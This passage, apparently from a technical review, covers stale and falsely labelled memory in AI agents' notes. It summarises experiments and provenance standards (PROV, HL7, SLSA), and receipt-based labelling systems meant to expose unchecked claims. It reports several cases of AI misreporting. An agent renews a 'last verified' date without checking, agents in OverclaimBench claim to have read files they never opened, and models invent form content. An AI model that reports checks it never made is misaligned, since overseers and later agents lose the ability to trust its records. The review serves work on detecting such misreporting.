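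The last row suggests that models can use dates when given a rule for using them. Dates alone had almost no effect, but with the rule, a single check was nearly always enough. This was an easy case, because only one memory fitted the combined rule. The simpler rule also had an advantage, because the outdated warning concerned the most tempting action. In a project with dozens of valid restrictions, an agent following either rule could use up its checks confirming restrictions that still hold.

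### A field that asks for a check

A record can also specify which memory needs checking. In a September follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) tests a field named VERIFY_PRIORITY in the inherited notes. The agent can make only one check, and the discount memory now omits the warning given in its source. In one version, the field contains only that memory's number. In another, it contains a description of the same length: "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take".

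Without the field, agents opened the discount record in 1.7% of episodes and mostly checked the memory that supported their current plan. A field with only the number raised that rate to 56.2%, and a field with the reason raised it to 91.2%, a difference of 35 points across six models. Later runs added two newer Claude models and a field with both the reason and the number.

| Model | No field | Number | Reason | Reason and number |
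|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0–7.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 15% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 0% |

The 35-point difference comes entirely from the three Claude models in the original group, since the GPT models followed both versions every time. On a separate panel of nine models, eight of them from other developers, models reached the right record in 83.3% of episodes with the reason and 76.1% with the number. The 95% interval for this difference ran from 0.0 to 14.4 points, so the result narrowly missed the registered criterion, which required the lower end to be above zero. Some models on this panel did better with the number.

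More information sometimes made the field less effective. Opus 5 and Fable 5 almost never opened the record when the number was added after the reason, though each had followed the reason alone every time. Adding "(set by the operator; follow it)" raised Opus 5's count from 1 of 25 episodes to all 25. In another test, Opus 5 followed the combined field in 13 of 40 episodes when its label included "set today", and in none when the label said "inherited". These models may distrust an unexplained pointer in old notes, but the study doesn't establish why they ignored it.

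Small changes in wording also mattered. When the reason mentioned a direction "not currently in your plan", Opus 5 followed it in 7 of 40 episodes and Fable 5 in all 40. Changing a single letter that told the agent which of two plans was active raised the rate of opening the discount record from 10% to 88%. Agents seem to choose what to check based on what they intend to do far more reliably than on the age of their notes.

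Getting an agent to make the check can change its decision in either direction. With the stated reason, Opus 5 switched to the correct action in every episode where a newer record had withdrawn the warning. In the same test, Fable 5.1 opened the record in 2 of 25 episodes with the reason, down from 12 without it, and its correct decisions fell by 32 points.

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) studies a broader version of the choice, with verification as one of four explicit options. For example, an assistant might verify a month-old note that a restaurant is open tonight before relying on it. According to Nakayashiki, the paper found a gap between models' statements and their actions, and prompts with examples or a stated policy increased verification.

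Nakayashiki alone wrote both studies with six memories, and their scenarios are invented. The follow-up tried 72 more scenarios written by a model. Adding the number lowered the rate again for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but it raised the rate for Haiku 4.5 and made little difference for several other models. Nakayashiki strengthened the studies by fixing the analysis plans in advance and scoring the decisions with programs rather than another model. Other researchers would still need to repeat the experiments on real project notes before anyone could rely on a particular rule or wording.

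### Labels that carry too much weight

The experiments so far mostly show that labels have too little effect on checking, though a label can have too much effect when a model judges a text it has already been given.

The clearest evidence comes from Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?* They gave five models ten survey answers from an anonymous person and asked them to forecast that person's answers to other questions. Some prompts added a country label, which the researchers had drawn at random from six. One version did not explain where the label came from, while another stated that each country was equally likely to be chosen, regardless of the person's record. A model that understood this explanation should have ignored the country.

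The label moved the forecasts towards the named country's typical answers by 0.214 in both versions, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between that country's answers and the six-country average. The explanation reduced this shift by 0.0003 (95% interval −0.0157 to 0.0166). In a second set of people, the reduction was 0.043, with a wider interval of −0.136 to 0.254. The explanation may have some effect, but the audit did not find a reliable one.

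The models had some reason to pay attention to countries in general. When the prompt gave the true country and labeled it as true, forecasting error fell by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 2. The random label increased error by only about 0.01, and in the main set of people that could have been chance. Lyu and colleagues also chose the seven survey questions because country helps predict the answers. Still, telling the models plainly that a label was uninformative didn't stop them from using it, which is worrying for agent notes. A warning such as "date added automatically, not a check" might fail in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested that.

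Dates can also affect judgements of relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for a search query, then rank the passages again with an invented publication date added to each. They dated the last-placed passage 1 January 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage was dated 1926.

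After the second ranking, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the collection. Sorting purely by date would have made them 90 years newer, so the models still relied mostly on content. The shift may overstate the influence of dates, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any random reshuffling would have made them newer.

Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant, then added a 1980 date to the passage a model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Four open models switched their preference in 8.9% to 25.2% of pairs. The study did not test pairs with the same date on both passages, so some of these switches may have come from adding any text at all rather than from the difference in dates. Larger models generally switched less often, and all the models in the study are now old.

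*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) controls for random variation more tightly. It changes only the date that software inserts into the hidden text before a user's message. Rerunning a model with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date. On dates selected to do the most harm, some Llama 3 models scored worse, mostly because they refused to answer questions that had nothing to do with the date.

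### Old documents and the dates on them

Models trust a record partly because of its labels, but they also tend to believe whatever text they receive. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 changes to official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models documents that stated the old position, and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without a document.

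An outdated document changed 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers to wrong ones, and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though neither model was told to trust it. When the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. Newer and stronger models had the same weakness. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right by itself. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their deference helps when the document is current.

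Once the prompt told a model to follow the document, describing it as "most current" had no detectable further effect. In a separate test, models sometimes identified a document as outdated or uncertain and followed it anyway. A false "CURRENT" on the billing note may therefore do less damage than the sentence about XML below it, at least for a model told to use the project notes.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could work out from dates that advice no longer applied. In each of 50 cases, they gave four models an old document twice, once with an evaluation date before the advice changed and once with a date after. The dates alone changed the answers only a little. With a prompt that also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in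 all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved less.

A publication date doesn't show when the information in a note stops being true. An agent that knows a note about the billing format dates from October and that today is in December still has to work out whether the format changed in between. If the note is labelled "XML until 15 November", the agent only has to compare dates, but someone must notice the change before they can write that label.

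### Judging a record without checking it

These results fit together if a label can affect a model's answer either by changing how much the model relies on a text it already has or by leading it to look for information it doesn't have. A model can favor one text over another just by comparing them, but before making a useful check it has to recognize that the text may be out of date, see that a change would affect the task, and choose this check over others it could make. A date helps with the first of these steps but is little help with the other two.

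In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, all six models chose the trusted memory in all 990 cases where they could see both a trusted and an untrusted one. When they had only an untrusted memory to act on, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used it, GPT-6.1 Terra used it in 145 of 214 cases, and Llama used it in 347 of 349. Some models therefore ignored the label when they had no better alternative, which is the situation of an agent that finds a single note about the billing service.

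Because of the same difference, false dates do more harm than accurate old dates do good. An agent that finds both the XML note and an older, correct note about JSON may well believe the XML note because its date is later, and neither date would prompt the agent to check the gateway configuration. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar risk in software that chooses documents for a model. Ranking by both relevance and date reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could lead the software to favour outdated documents.

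This explanation combines experiments on different models and tasks, none of which varied a "last verified" line. It is consistent with *STALE*, in which models often recognised an outdated memory when asked about it but still went along with requests based on it. It also explains why forcing a check worked so well in Nakayashiki's experiment, since the agent no longer had to decide that the check was worth making.

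People can also doubt an answer without acting on that doubt. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that compared the claims in a model's answers with claims and evidence from the source documents. The researchers trusted the answers less than with ordinary citations but edited the text in much the same way. They valued checking individual claims in principle, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from doing much of it.

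## Provenance records and the W3C PROV standard

The billing note's header lists its source only as "gateway configuration". To judge the note, a reader would also need to know which version of that file the agent read, when the agent read it, and what has happened to the file since. A record's *provenance* is an account of what the record came from, what activity produced it, and who carried out that activity. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards, released PROV, a standard for recording provenance in a form that software can process. PROV can describe the billing case far more precisely than the header does, but an agent can write a false account in either one just as easily.

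### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the PROV data model, which starts from three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity*, such as editing a file, takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software, so an AI agent counts as one.

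The fixed aspects matter for anything that changes. When a traffic light turns from green to red, Moreau and Missier treat the green light as one entity that has ended and the red light as another. Likewise, the gateway configuration that specified XML and the one that specifies JSON are two entities. One day's BBC News home page is a specialization of the page found at that address on any day. In the same way, both gateway configurations are specializations of the gateway configuration in general, and the header names only that general configuration.

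Relations connect the three types. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what has already happened.

| Relation | Meaning | Time it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| `used(activity, entity)` | The activity began to use the entity | When the use began |
| `wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity)` | The activity finished producing the entity | When the entity was complete |
| `wasDerivedFrom(new, old)` | The new entity is a transformation or update of the old one, or builds on it | None |
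| `wasAttributedTo(entity, agent)` | The agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence | None |
| `wasInvalidatedBy(entity, activity)` | The activity brought the entity to an end | When the ending began |

Two other relations are useful for agents' records. `actedOnBehalfOf` can link a subagent to its main agent, which keeps some of the responsibility for the subagent's work. A derivation can also be marked as a quotation, meaning that the new entity repeats part of the old one. If every handoff that copied the sentence about XML had a quotation link, software could tell whether the configuration was read once and copied twice or read three separate times.

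PROV's optional times can express most of what a reader needs to judge freshness. The note's write time is its generation time. The claim's valid time runs from the generation of the configuration's XML version to that version's invalidation. The closest match for the check time is the time on `used`, when the agent began to read the configuration. But the agent may not have checked the claim then, since it can open the configuration to copy a different setting and never look at the billing format.

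PROV has no test for whether one thing derives from another. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from that paint. They leave open how to establish a derivation, so whoever writes the provenance record decides whether there is one.

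### The billing note in PROV, twice

Here is roughly what the header implies, in PROV's own notation. The version of the note with the November header is `note2`.

```
used(review, config, 2026-11-28T10:01:00)
wasGeneratedBy(note2, review, 2026-11-28T10:04:00)
wasDerivedFrom(note2, config)
wasAssociatedWith(review, assistant)
wasAttributedTo(note2, assistant)
```

On this account, the assistant carried out a review on 28 November, read the configuration during it, and based the note on what it read. The transcripts and the configuration's change history give a different account:

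```
used(reading, config1, 2026-10-29T09:30:00)
wasGeneratedBy(note1, reading, 2026-10-29T09:34:00)
wasDerivedFrom(note1, config1)
wasAssociatedWith(reading, assistant)

wasInvalidatedBy(config1, change, 2026-11-15T14:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(config2, change, 2026-11-15T14:00:00)
wasDerivedFrom(config2, config1)
wasAssociatedWith(change, engineer)

used(edit, note1, 2026-11-28T10:01:00)
wasGeneratedBy(note2, edit, 2026-11-28T10:04:00)
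wasDerivedFrom(note2, note1)
wasAssociatedWith(edit, assistant)
wasAttributedTo(note2, assistant)
```

In this version, the November note comes from the October note, and only the October note comes from the configuration. A program that followed the links back from `note2` would reach `config1` in two steps and find that the engineer's change ended it on 15 November, which would be a good reason to open the current configuration. The header's account contains no such warning, because it mentions only one configuration and records no change to it.

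### Consistent accounts can be false

The two accounts of how the agent produced `note2` can't both be right, so a validator that rejected the false one would be very useful. PROV has a validation procedure, and *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) sets out the rules an account must satisfy to be valid.

A validator first adds whatever the statements imply. For example, if a note is attributed to an assistant, some activity involving that assistant must have produced it. The validator then merges partial statements about the same thing and works out the order in which events must have happened. An entity must exist before an activity can use it, a use must fall between the start and end of its activity, and a derived entity must be newer than its source. An account is invalid if these requirements would place an event before itself. The rules also exclude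 some combinations, such as an identifier that refers to both an entity and an activity.

For the header's account, the main ordering requirements are:

- start of `review` ≤ reading of `config` ≤ end of `review`
- start of `review` ≤ completion of `note2` ≤ end of `review`
- creation of `config` ≤ reading of `config`
- creation of `config` < completion of `note2`

Here "≤" means "no later than" and "<" means "strictly before". These requirements contain no loop and the account breaks no other rule, so it is valid. The longer account is valid too.

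Cheney and colleagues write that validity, as they define it, is closer to what logicians call consistency. A companion W3C document shows that valid accounts correspond to satisfiable theories, meaning that all their statements could be true together. The assistant didn't open the configuration on 28 November, but nothing in the header's account rules out that it did.

Merging the accounts doesn't expose the false one either. Suppose someone merges them and uses the identifier `config1` for the configuration in both. In the merged account, the assistant reads `config1` on 28 November, 13 days after the engineer's change invalidated it. PROV requires every use of an entity to come before its invalidation, but Cheney and colleagues ignore the recorded times when they check the order of events, because different systems' clocks may disagree. Without the times, the statements are consistent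 with a long review in which the assistant read the configuration before the engineer changed it and finished the note afterwards. The merged account is therefore valid, although software may flag the dates as suspicious.

Validation still catches some faults. If a note cites a handoff as its source and the handoff cites the note, each must be strictly older than the other, which is impossible. Agents that copy from each other's files could produce such a loop, and a validator would find it if the graph treats each file as a single entity. If the graph has a separate entity for each version, the same copying may be consistent.

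### Accounts of accounts

PROV can record who wrote a set of provenance statements, which helps when two accounts disagree. It groups the statements in a *bundle*, a named set that is also an entity and can therefore have provenance of its own. In Moreau and Missier's example, Bob sees someone create the first version of a report, and Alice sees someone derive a second version from it. Each observer's statements go into a separate bundle attributed to that observer.

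For the billing note, the header's account could go into a bundle called `claimed` and the transcript's into one called `logged`:

```
entity(claimed, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(claimed, assistant)
entity(logged, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(logged, harness)
```

A reader could now see that the review of 28 November appears only in the assistant's account. A validator would still report no error, because it checks each bundle separately. Detecting the discrepancy requires another program or a person who reads both accounts.

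Combining bundles can also lose the record of who made each statement. Moreau and Missier describe an aggregator that merges Bob's and Alice's statements into a third bundle, which is attributed to the aggregator and derived from the first two. The new bundle doesn't show which statements came from Bob and which came from Alice. A reader can recover that from the original bundles, but only if someone has kept them.

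### Support and contradiction

Even a complete and true account in PROV wouldn't show whether the configuration supports the sentence in the note. If the agent had opened the configuration in October, misread it, and written "XML" when the setting was JSON, the statements about `reading`, `config1` and `note1` would be the same. They would also be true, because the note would still derive from the configuration.

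*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, describes an agent's run with nine relations. Seven keep or refine something already in PROV. The other two, Support and Contradict, have no counterpart there because they compare the content of two items, while PROV records how items came about. The nine relations fall into four families according to how someone would establish them.

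| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the two contents; Invalidate also depends on authority and timing | The new configuration contradicts the sentence about XML |
| Content derivation | Derive | Ask whether one content is a transformation of the other | The October sentence derives from the old configuration |
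| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Remove the influence, run the step again and see what changes | The December agent writes code for XML because of the note |
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | Read the harness's log | The assistant opened the configuration on 29 October |

The information that leads an agent to a claim or action may not be the information that supports it. The false XML note, for example, led the December agent to write the wrong code but did not support that choice. A true document can also support a claim that was made without using it. In the earlier dashboard case, the agent reported that a link worked without seeing it. A later look at the dashboard might have supported the claim, but the agent's report would still not have been based on that look.

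Wang and colleagues also change the meaning of invalidation. In PROV, invalidation ends an entity's existence, so it describes what the engineer did to the old configuration but not what happened to the note, which still exists. In the survey's version, Invalidate marks an existing record as no longer fit to rely on, which is what a reader of the note needs to know. The new configuration contradicts the note because the two texts disagree. To conclude that it also invalidates the note, someone has to know that the configuration is the authority on the format and is newer than the note.

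Wang and colleagues recommend that a team auditing an agent with tools and a memory log at the level of steps, and spend the rest of its budget on the ability to replay runs and on a procedure for human judgements of support. Finer logs show more precisely which files the agent opened. But no log, however detailed, can show that a file supports a claim, which takes a judgement about content, or that the agent would have acted differently without the file, which takes a second run. For "last verified" lines, logs can therefore show whether the agent opened the right file, but not whether it read the file correctly.

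The survey is more useful as a source of distinctions than as a measure of the field. It collected works by following citations outward from 15 starting points, and its own team coded them without an independent second coder. It reports that no benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to action.

### Vocabularies that record checks

Other standards, such as PAV (Provenance, Authoring and Versioning), describe checking more directly than PROV does. PAV is a smaller vocabulary for web resources. Its property `sourceAccessedOn` gives the date when someone first consulted a source, and `sourceLastAccessedOn` gives the latest such date. The latest date can change even if the resource doesn't, for instance when someone looks at the source again and finds nothing to correct. With PAV, the billing note could show that it was last updated on 28 November and that its source was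 last consulted on 29 October. But consulting a source isn't always a check, and PAV's dates don't include a result.

The most detailed model for recording a check comes from health care. HL7, which publishes the health-data standard FHIR, developed the VerificationResult record for directories that combine information, such as where a doctor works, from several systems. HL7's *Resource VerificationResult* separates three kinds of information that a header like the billing note's combines. An AuditEvent holds technical details of who supplied a record and from where. A Provenance record describes where the content came from and what people may use it for. A VerificationResult describes the checks that someone made on the content. HL7 compares the last two to a painting's provenance, which is its chain of ownership, and its appraisal, which covers how an expert tested its authenticity. A complete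 chain of ownership doesn't prove that a painting is authentic, because the first owner may have forged it.

A VerificationResult is separate from the record it describes, and a record can have many of them over time even if it never changes. A clerk who phones an employee and confirms an address can record that check in a VerificationResult. `statusDate` is when the status last changed, `lastPerformed` is when someone last completed a check, including one that failed, and `nextScheduled` is when the next check is due. Editing a heading in the record would not require changing any of these dates.

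The resource has a place for most of the six claims that a reader takes from a "last verified" line:

| What the reader takes from the header | In PROV | In VerificationResult |
|---|---|---|
| A check took place | An activity, with whatever name the writer gives it | `status`, which separates "validated" from "attested" |
| It covered this claim | The entity that the activity used | `target`, and `targetLocation` for the part of the record |
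| It took place on the stated date | The time on `used` | `lastPerformed`, or `validationDate` for a check against the primary source |
| Whoever made it was able to judge | The agent responsible | `validator`, and `validationProcess` for the method |
| The result was positive | No standard field | `validationStatus`: successful, failed or unknown |
| Nothing has changed since | The source's invalidation, if anyone records it | No field, though `canPushUpdates` shows whether the source can send alerts |

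The distinction between "attested" and "validated" would be especially useful in agents' notes. "Attested" means that someone vouches for the information, while `validationType` shows whether it was checked against nothing, a primary source or several sources. An accurate status for the billing note on 28 November would have been "requires revalidation", which is also on the list.

More fields don't make a record more truthful, however. Of the fields in the table, HL7 requires only `status`, so a VerificationResult with the status "validated" and no target, date or method is still well formed. An agent that renews a date without checking could just as easily fill in `lastPerformed` and `validationProcess`, and the result would look more convincing than the one-line header. In the *PhantomFill* experiment, models invented content to complete a form, which is a reason to expect the same whenever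 an agent fills in these fields itself.

An HL7 implementation guide for a healthcare directory has the system create a verification record either at the time of the check or later, from internal log files. The basic resource, HL7's *VerificationResult*, has no dedicated field to show which of these happened. It is also far from a settled standard, since a recent development version still lists it as a trial-use draft at maturity level 1.

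### PROV for AI agents

Software can produce PROV statements while an agent works, so the agent doesn't have to write its own provenance. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for scientific computing, described in *PROV-AGENT*. Their provenance model adds an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and adds two kinds of activity, tool execution and model invocation. A model invocation uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response that the provenance graph attributes to the agent.

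The system, rather than the agent, records these events, using two small additions to a program. The first is a marker that a programmer puts above each tool's code, so that the software records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. The second is a wrapper around the language model that records each prompt and response, plus details such as the model's name and settings. If a tool relied on the model, the software links the tool's execution to that model call.

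Souza and colleagues designed the system around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts what different settings would do to the next layers, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among those settings. Each choice becomes part of the input for the following layer, so one bad decision can affect thousands of later ones. A researcher can follow the graph back from a suspicious layer through the agent's decision, the prompt and the scores to the sensor readings.

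The evaluation is preliminary. It shows that the graph can be used to answer such questions, but not how often it helps people find errors. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version also records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the model supports more detail.

For the billing note, this kind of capture would record the transcript's tool calls in a PROV graph. The graph would contain no reading of the configuration on 28 November, and this absence is the evidence against the header. But PROV-AGENT does not connect the words "last verified" with the reading that should accompany them. The graph treats the model's response as data the agent produced, regardless of its content.

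### Who recorded the link

The graph can serve as evidence against the header only because the harness wrote the graph and the agent wrote the header. Operating-systems researchers made a similar distinction in the 2000s, when they built storage systems that recorded provenance automatically. They called provenance *observed* if the system collected it by monitoring which files programs read and wrote, and *disclosed* if a program reported it. Observed provenance doesn't require the program to report anything, but it is often too coarse. If a program reads 20 files and writes one, the system's record doesn't show which of the 20 affected the result. The program may be able to report which ones did, but the reader then has to trust that report.

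In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort the links in an agent's provenance graph by origin in much the same spirit:

- *Instrumented* links come from the harness as events happen.
- *Inferred* links come from a person or a model that studies the run afterwards.
- *Declared* links come from the agent's own reports, and Wang and colleagues consider them the weakest.
- *Derived* links come from a calculation on the graph itself. For example, a program might connect the old configuration to the November note because a path of derivations runs between them, which suggests a possible contribution but doesn't establish support.

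These classes don't match the older pair exactly. An operating system treats a harness like any other program, so the harness's log would be disclosed provenance. For agents' notes, the important boundary is inside that program, between the code that runs tool calls and the model that writes text. If the agent's recorded reasoning includes "I have checked the gateway configuration", the check is still only declared, even though the harness logged the sentence. Wang and colleagues also treat a model's stated reasons as declared, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use.

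Their scheme needs an extension to cover notes. They class every Use link as instrumented, which is right for a graph that a harness builds. But a "last verified" line is in effect a Use link that the agent declares. The agents in OverclaimBench declared hundreds of false Use links by reporting that they had read files they had never opened.

Consider what would have happened if the assistant really had opened the configuration on 28 November. A harness that produces PROV would have recorded:

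```
used(review, config, 2026-11-28T10:01:00)
```

This is the first line of the account that the header implies. A program that translated the agent's header into PROV would write the same line whether or not the agent had opened anything. The two lines have very different value as evidence, but readers could not tell them apart. PROV treats an account as a set of statements, so if the harness and the agent both add this line to one graph, it counts once.

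An example with invented numbers shows how much this loses. Suppose, as in the first example of reading a header, that the agent declares a check in 95% of sessions where it makes one and 60% of sessions where it doesn't. Suppose also that the harness records a reading of the configuration in 99% of sessions with a check and, through some fault, in 0.1% of sessions without one. The agent's errors and the harness's errors are independent. Before seeing either record, a reader thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't make a check.

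| What the reader sees | Ratio of the two rates | Chance that the agent checked |
|---|---|---|
| A declared line, with no harness records available | 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 61% |
| A line of unknown origin in a merged graph | 0.9995 ÷ 0.6004 ≈ 1.7 | 62% |
| An instrumented line | 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990 | 99.9% |
| A declared line with no instrumented line beside it | 0.0095 ÷ 0.5994 ≈ 0.016 | 1.6% |

In the merged graph, the line appears if either the agent or the harness supplies it, and the agent supplies it so freely that the harness's careful records add almost nothing. If the graph keeps the two origins separate, the same information is nearly enough to establish whether the check happened. The last row is the billing case, where the agent's line appears without one from the harness. This is strong evidence that the agent didn't check, because a real check would almost certainly have left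 a harness line too. That inference depends on the harness recording nearly every reading. If the agent could open the configuration through a tool that the harness doesn't monitor, the missing line would be much weaker evidence.

PROV already has room for the missing information. A bundle can carry the name of whoever supplied it, and most relations accept extra attributes:

```
used(review, config, 2026-11-28T10:01:00, [ ex:origin="declared" ])
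```

PROV gives no meaning to an attribute that records a claim's origin, so every program that reads the graph would have to know what it stands for. The attribute would also have to survive merging, summarising and copying, which often strip qualifications from agents' notes. The agent must not be able to set it, because a label of "instrumented" would then be no more reliable than the agent's own label of "verified". The harness therefore has to add the origin itself and, where records pass between systems, protect it with something like a signature.

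## Labels computed from tool calls

The obvious remedy for unreliable "last verified" lines is to have software with access to the agent's tool calls write the check time and status, instead of the agent. The agent can still propose the claim itself, such as that the billing service returns XML.

*Gamma* (2026), a memory system for manipulation tasks, separates proposing claims from verifying them because its models are "fluent proposers, not reliable reporters". The models propose claims, for example that a step of the task is complete, and a fixed verifier compares each claim with the current camera frames. The verifier can admit, correct, reject or defer the claim. A deferred claim has no effect until later evidence settles it.

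### Keeping the label out of the builder's hands

The software industry already handles a similar problem like this. A build platform takes source code and runs the developers' own build steps to turn it into a package that others can install. People who install the package want to know which source code it came from. If a build step wrote that account, it could name the wrong source, by mistake or on purpose. SLSA, an industry specification for securing the software supply chain, sets three levels for such provenance:

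- At Level 1, provenance has to exist, but nothing is required of its accuracy.
- At Level 2, the platform's control plane (the part that manages the builds) has to generate the provenance, and readers must be able to confirm its origin, normally through a digital signature.
- At Level 3, the build steps must have no access to the signing key. The control plane must also generate or verify every field, with a few exceptions such as the names of the output files.

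In these terms, the agent is a build step, the harness is the control plane, and the billing header is at Level 1.

Signing a file wouldn't be enough if the agent wrote its header, because the agent would still have chosen the date. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, likewise states that its guarantee "rests on who set the field, not on who signed the bytes".

### The labelling algorithm

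A *receipt* is an entry, made by the harness or the called service, showing that a particular tool call took place and what it returned. To turn receipts into labels, software needs the text of each claim, its source, and a test. The test specifies which part of the source the claim is about and what value would make the claim true. For the billing note, the source is the gateway configuration, and the test is whether the billing format setting equals XML.

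The software also uses *hashes*, which are short codes computed from pieces of data. In practice, any change to the data changes the code.

```
label(claim):
    if hash(claim.text) ≠ claim.test.text_hash:
        return "unchecked"

    found = receipts where the call succeeded
            and its target is claim.source
            and its output contains the part that claim.test examines
    if found is empty:
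        return "unchecked"

    last = the most recent receipt in found
    if claim.test fails on last.output:
        return "contradicted", last.time
    if hash(that part of the source now) ≠ hash(that part of last.output):
        return "stale", last.time
    return "checked", last.time
```

The first step clears the label if someone has reworded the claim since writing the test, because the old test may no longer fit. The search for receipts and the test then cover the four conditions for a true "verified" label. A failed call never counts. Here is what the algorithm returns for the sentence about XML:

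| Date | What happened | New receipt for the setting | Computed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The agent opened the configuration, saw XML and wrote the note | Yes | Checked, 29 October |
| 15 November | An engineer changed the setting to JSON | No | Stale, last checked 29 October |
| 28 November | The agent edited a heading in the note | No | Stale, last checked 29 October |

The edit on 28 November does not change the label, because it produced no receipt for the configuration and left the sentence about XML unchanged. An agent that reads the note in December sees that the sentence is out of date. If the agent opens the configuration, the new receipt changes the label to "contradicted". If it then corrects the sentence to JSON and someone updates the test, the same receipt supports the new claim.

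One hash has to cover only the claim, and the other only the part of the source that supports it. If the software hashed the whole note, the heading edit would clear the label on every claim in it. If it hashed the whole configuration file, any edit to that file would mark the billing claim as stale, even if the format stayed the same. A system that can only hash whole files should use a weaker label, such as "source changed".

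### Clearing a label when something further back fails

The algorithm uses only a claim's immediate source. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies claims that depend on a longer chain. In its example, an agent checks a software library before publishing it. The library uses another component, which depends on a signing key, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory correctly records that the library passed, but that entry doesn't mention the key.

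The Tether system records a pass only when the verification tool returned one, and stores the exact versions that the result depends on. Whenever the agent reads its memory, software traces these dependencies through the whole store. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the pass as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the objects that had a failure further up the chain. With Tether, they published 0.3%, and they made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

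This result depends on links that a language model writes. The model found 99.8% of them when the text stating a dependency appeared alongside the check. When the two appeared in separate sessions, agents with Tether published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing objects. The rule about newer versions is cautious, since a new version doesn't necessarily break anything. The rule still applies after a successful re-check, so the agent has to repeat that check every time it needs the result.

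### NABAOS

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applies receipts to what an agent tells its user. Suppose a user asks the agent to look for emails from Alice. The system, NABAOS, then works as follows:

1. The model requests an email search, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts from the output (such as the senders' names), the time and the duration.
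3. The harness signs the receipt with an HMAC, a code that depends on both the data and a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that never happened.
4. The harness gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier.
5. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with a type and the receipt that supports it.
6. Software looks up each receipt, confirms the signature and compares the claim with the receipt.

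The types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. Each type gets a different comparison.

| Type of claim | Example | What the software looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Alice sent you three emails" | The same count and facts on the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | Emails from Alice, as the basis for the inference |
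| External source | "According to Reuters, rates will rise" | A call that fetched the source |
| Absence | "No emails matched" | A receipt with zero results |
| Ungrounded | An opinion | Nothing, so the software marks the claim as unverifiable |

The types are useful for notes as well, because "the billing service returns XML" and "the billing service probably returns XML" need different support.

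Basu's signature formula covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the result count and the extracted facts, although the text says that changing the count would invalidate the signature. The software compares claims with the count and the facts, so an implementer should add both to the signature.

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 scenarios for each of six error types.

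| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The software added less than 15 milliseconds per response and flagged 4% of the correct scenarios by mistake. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87%. Two thirds of the test scenarios contained an error, which is far more than most users would see. If only one response in 20 contained an error, nearly half of the flags would be false alarms.

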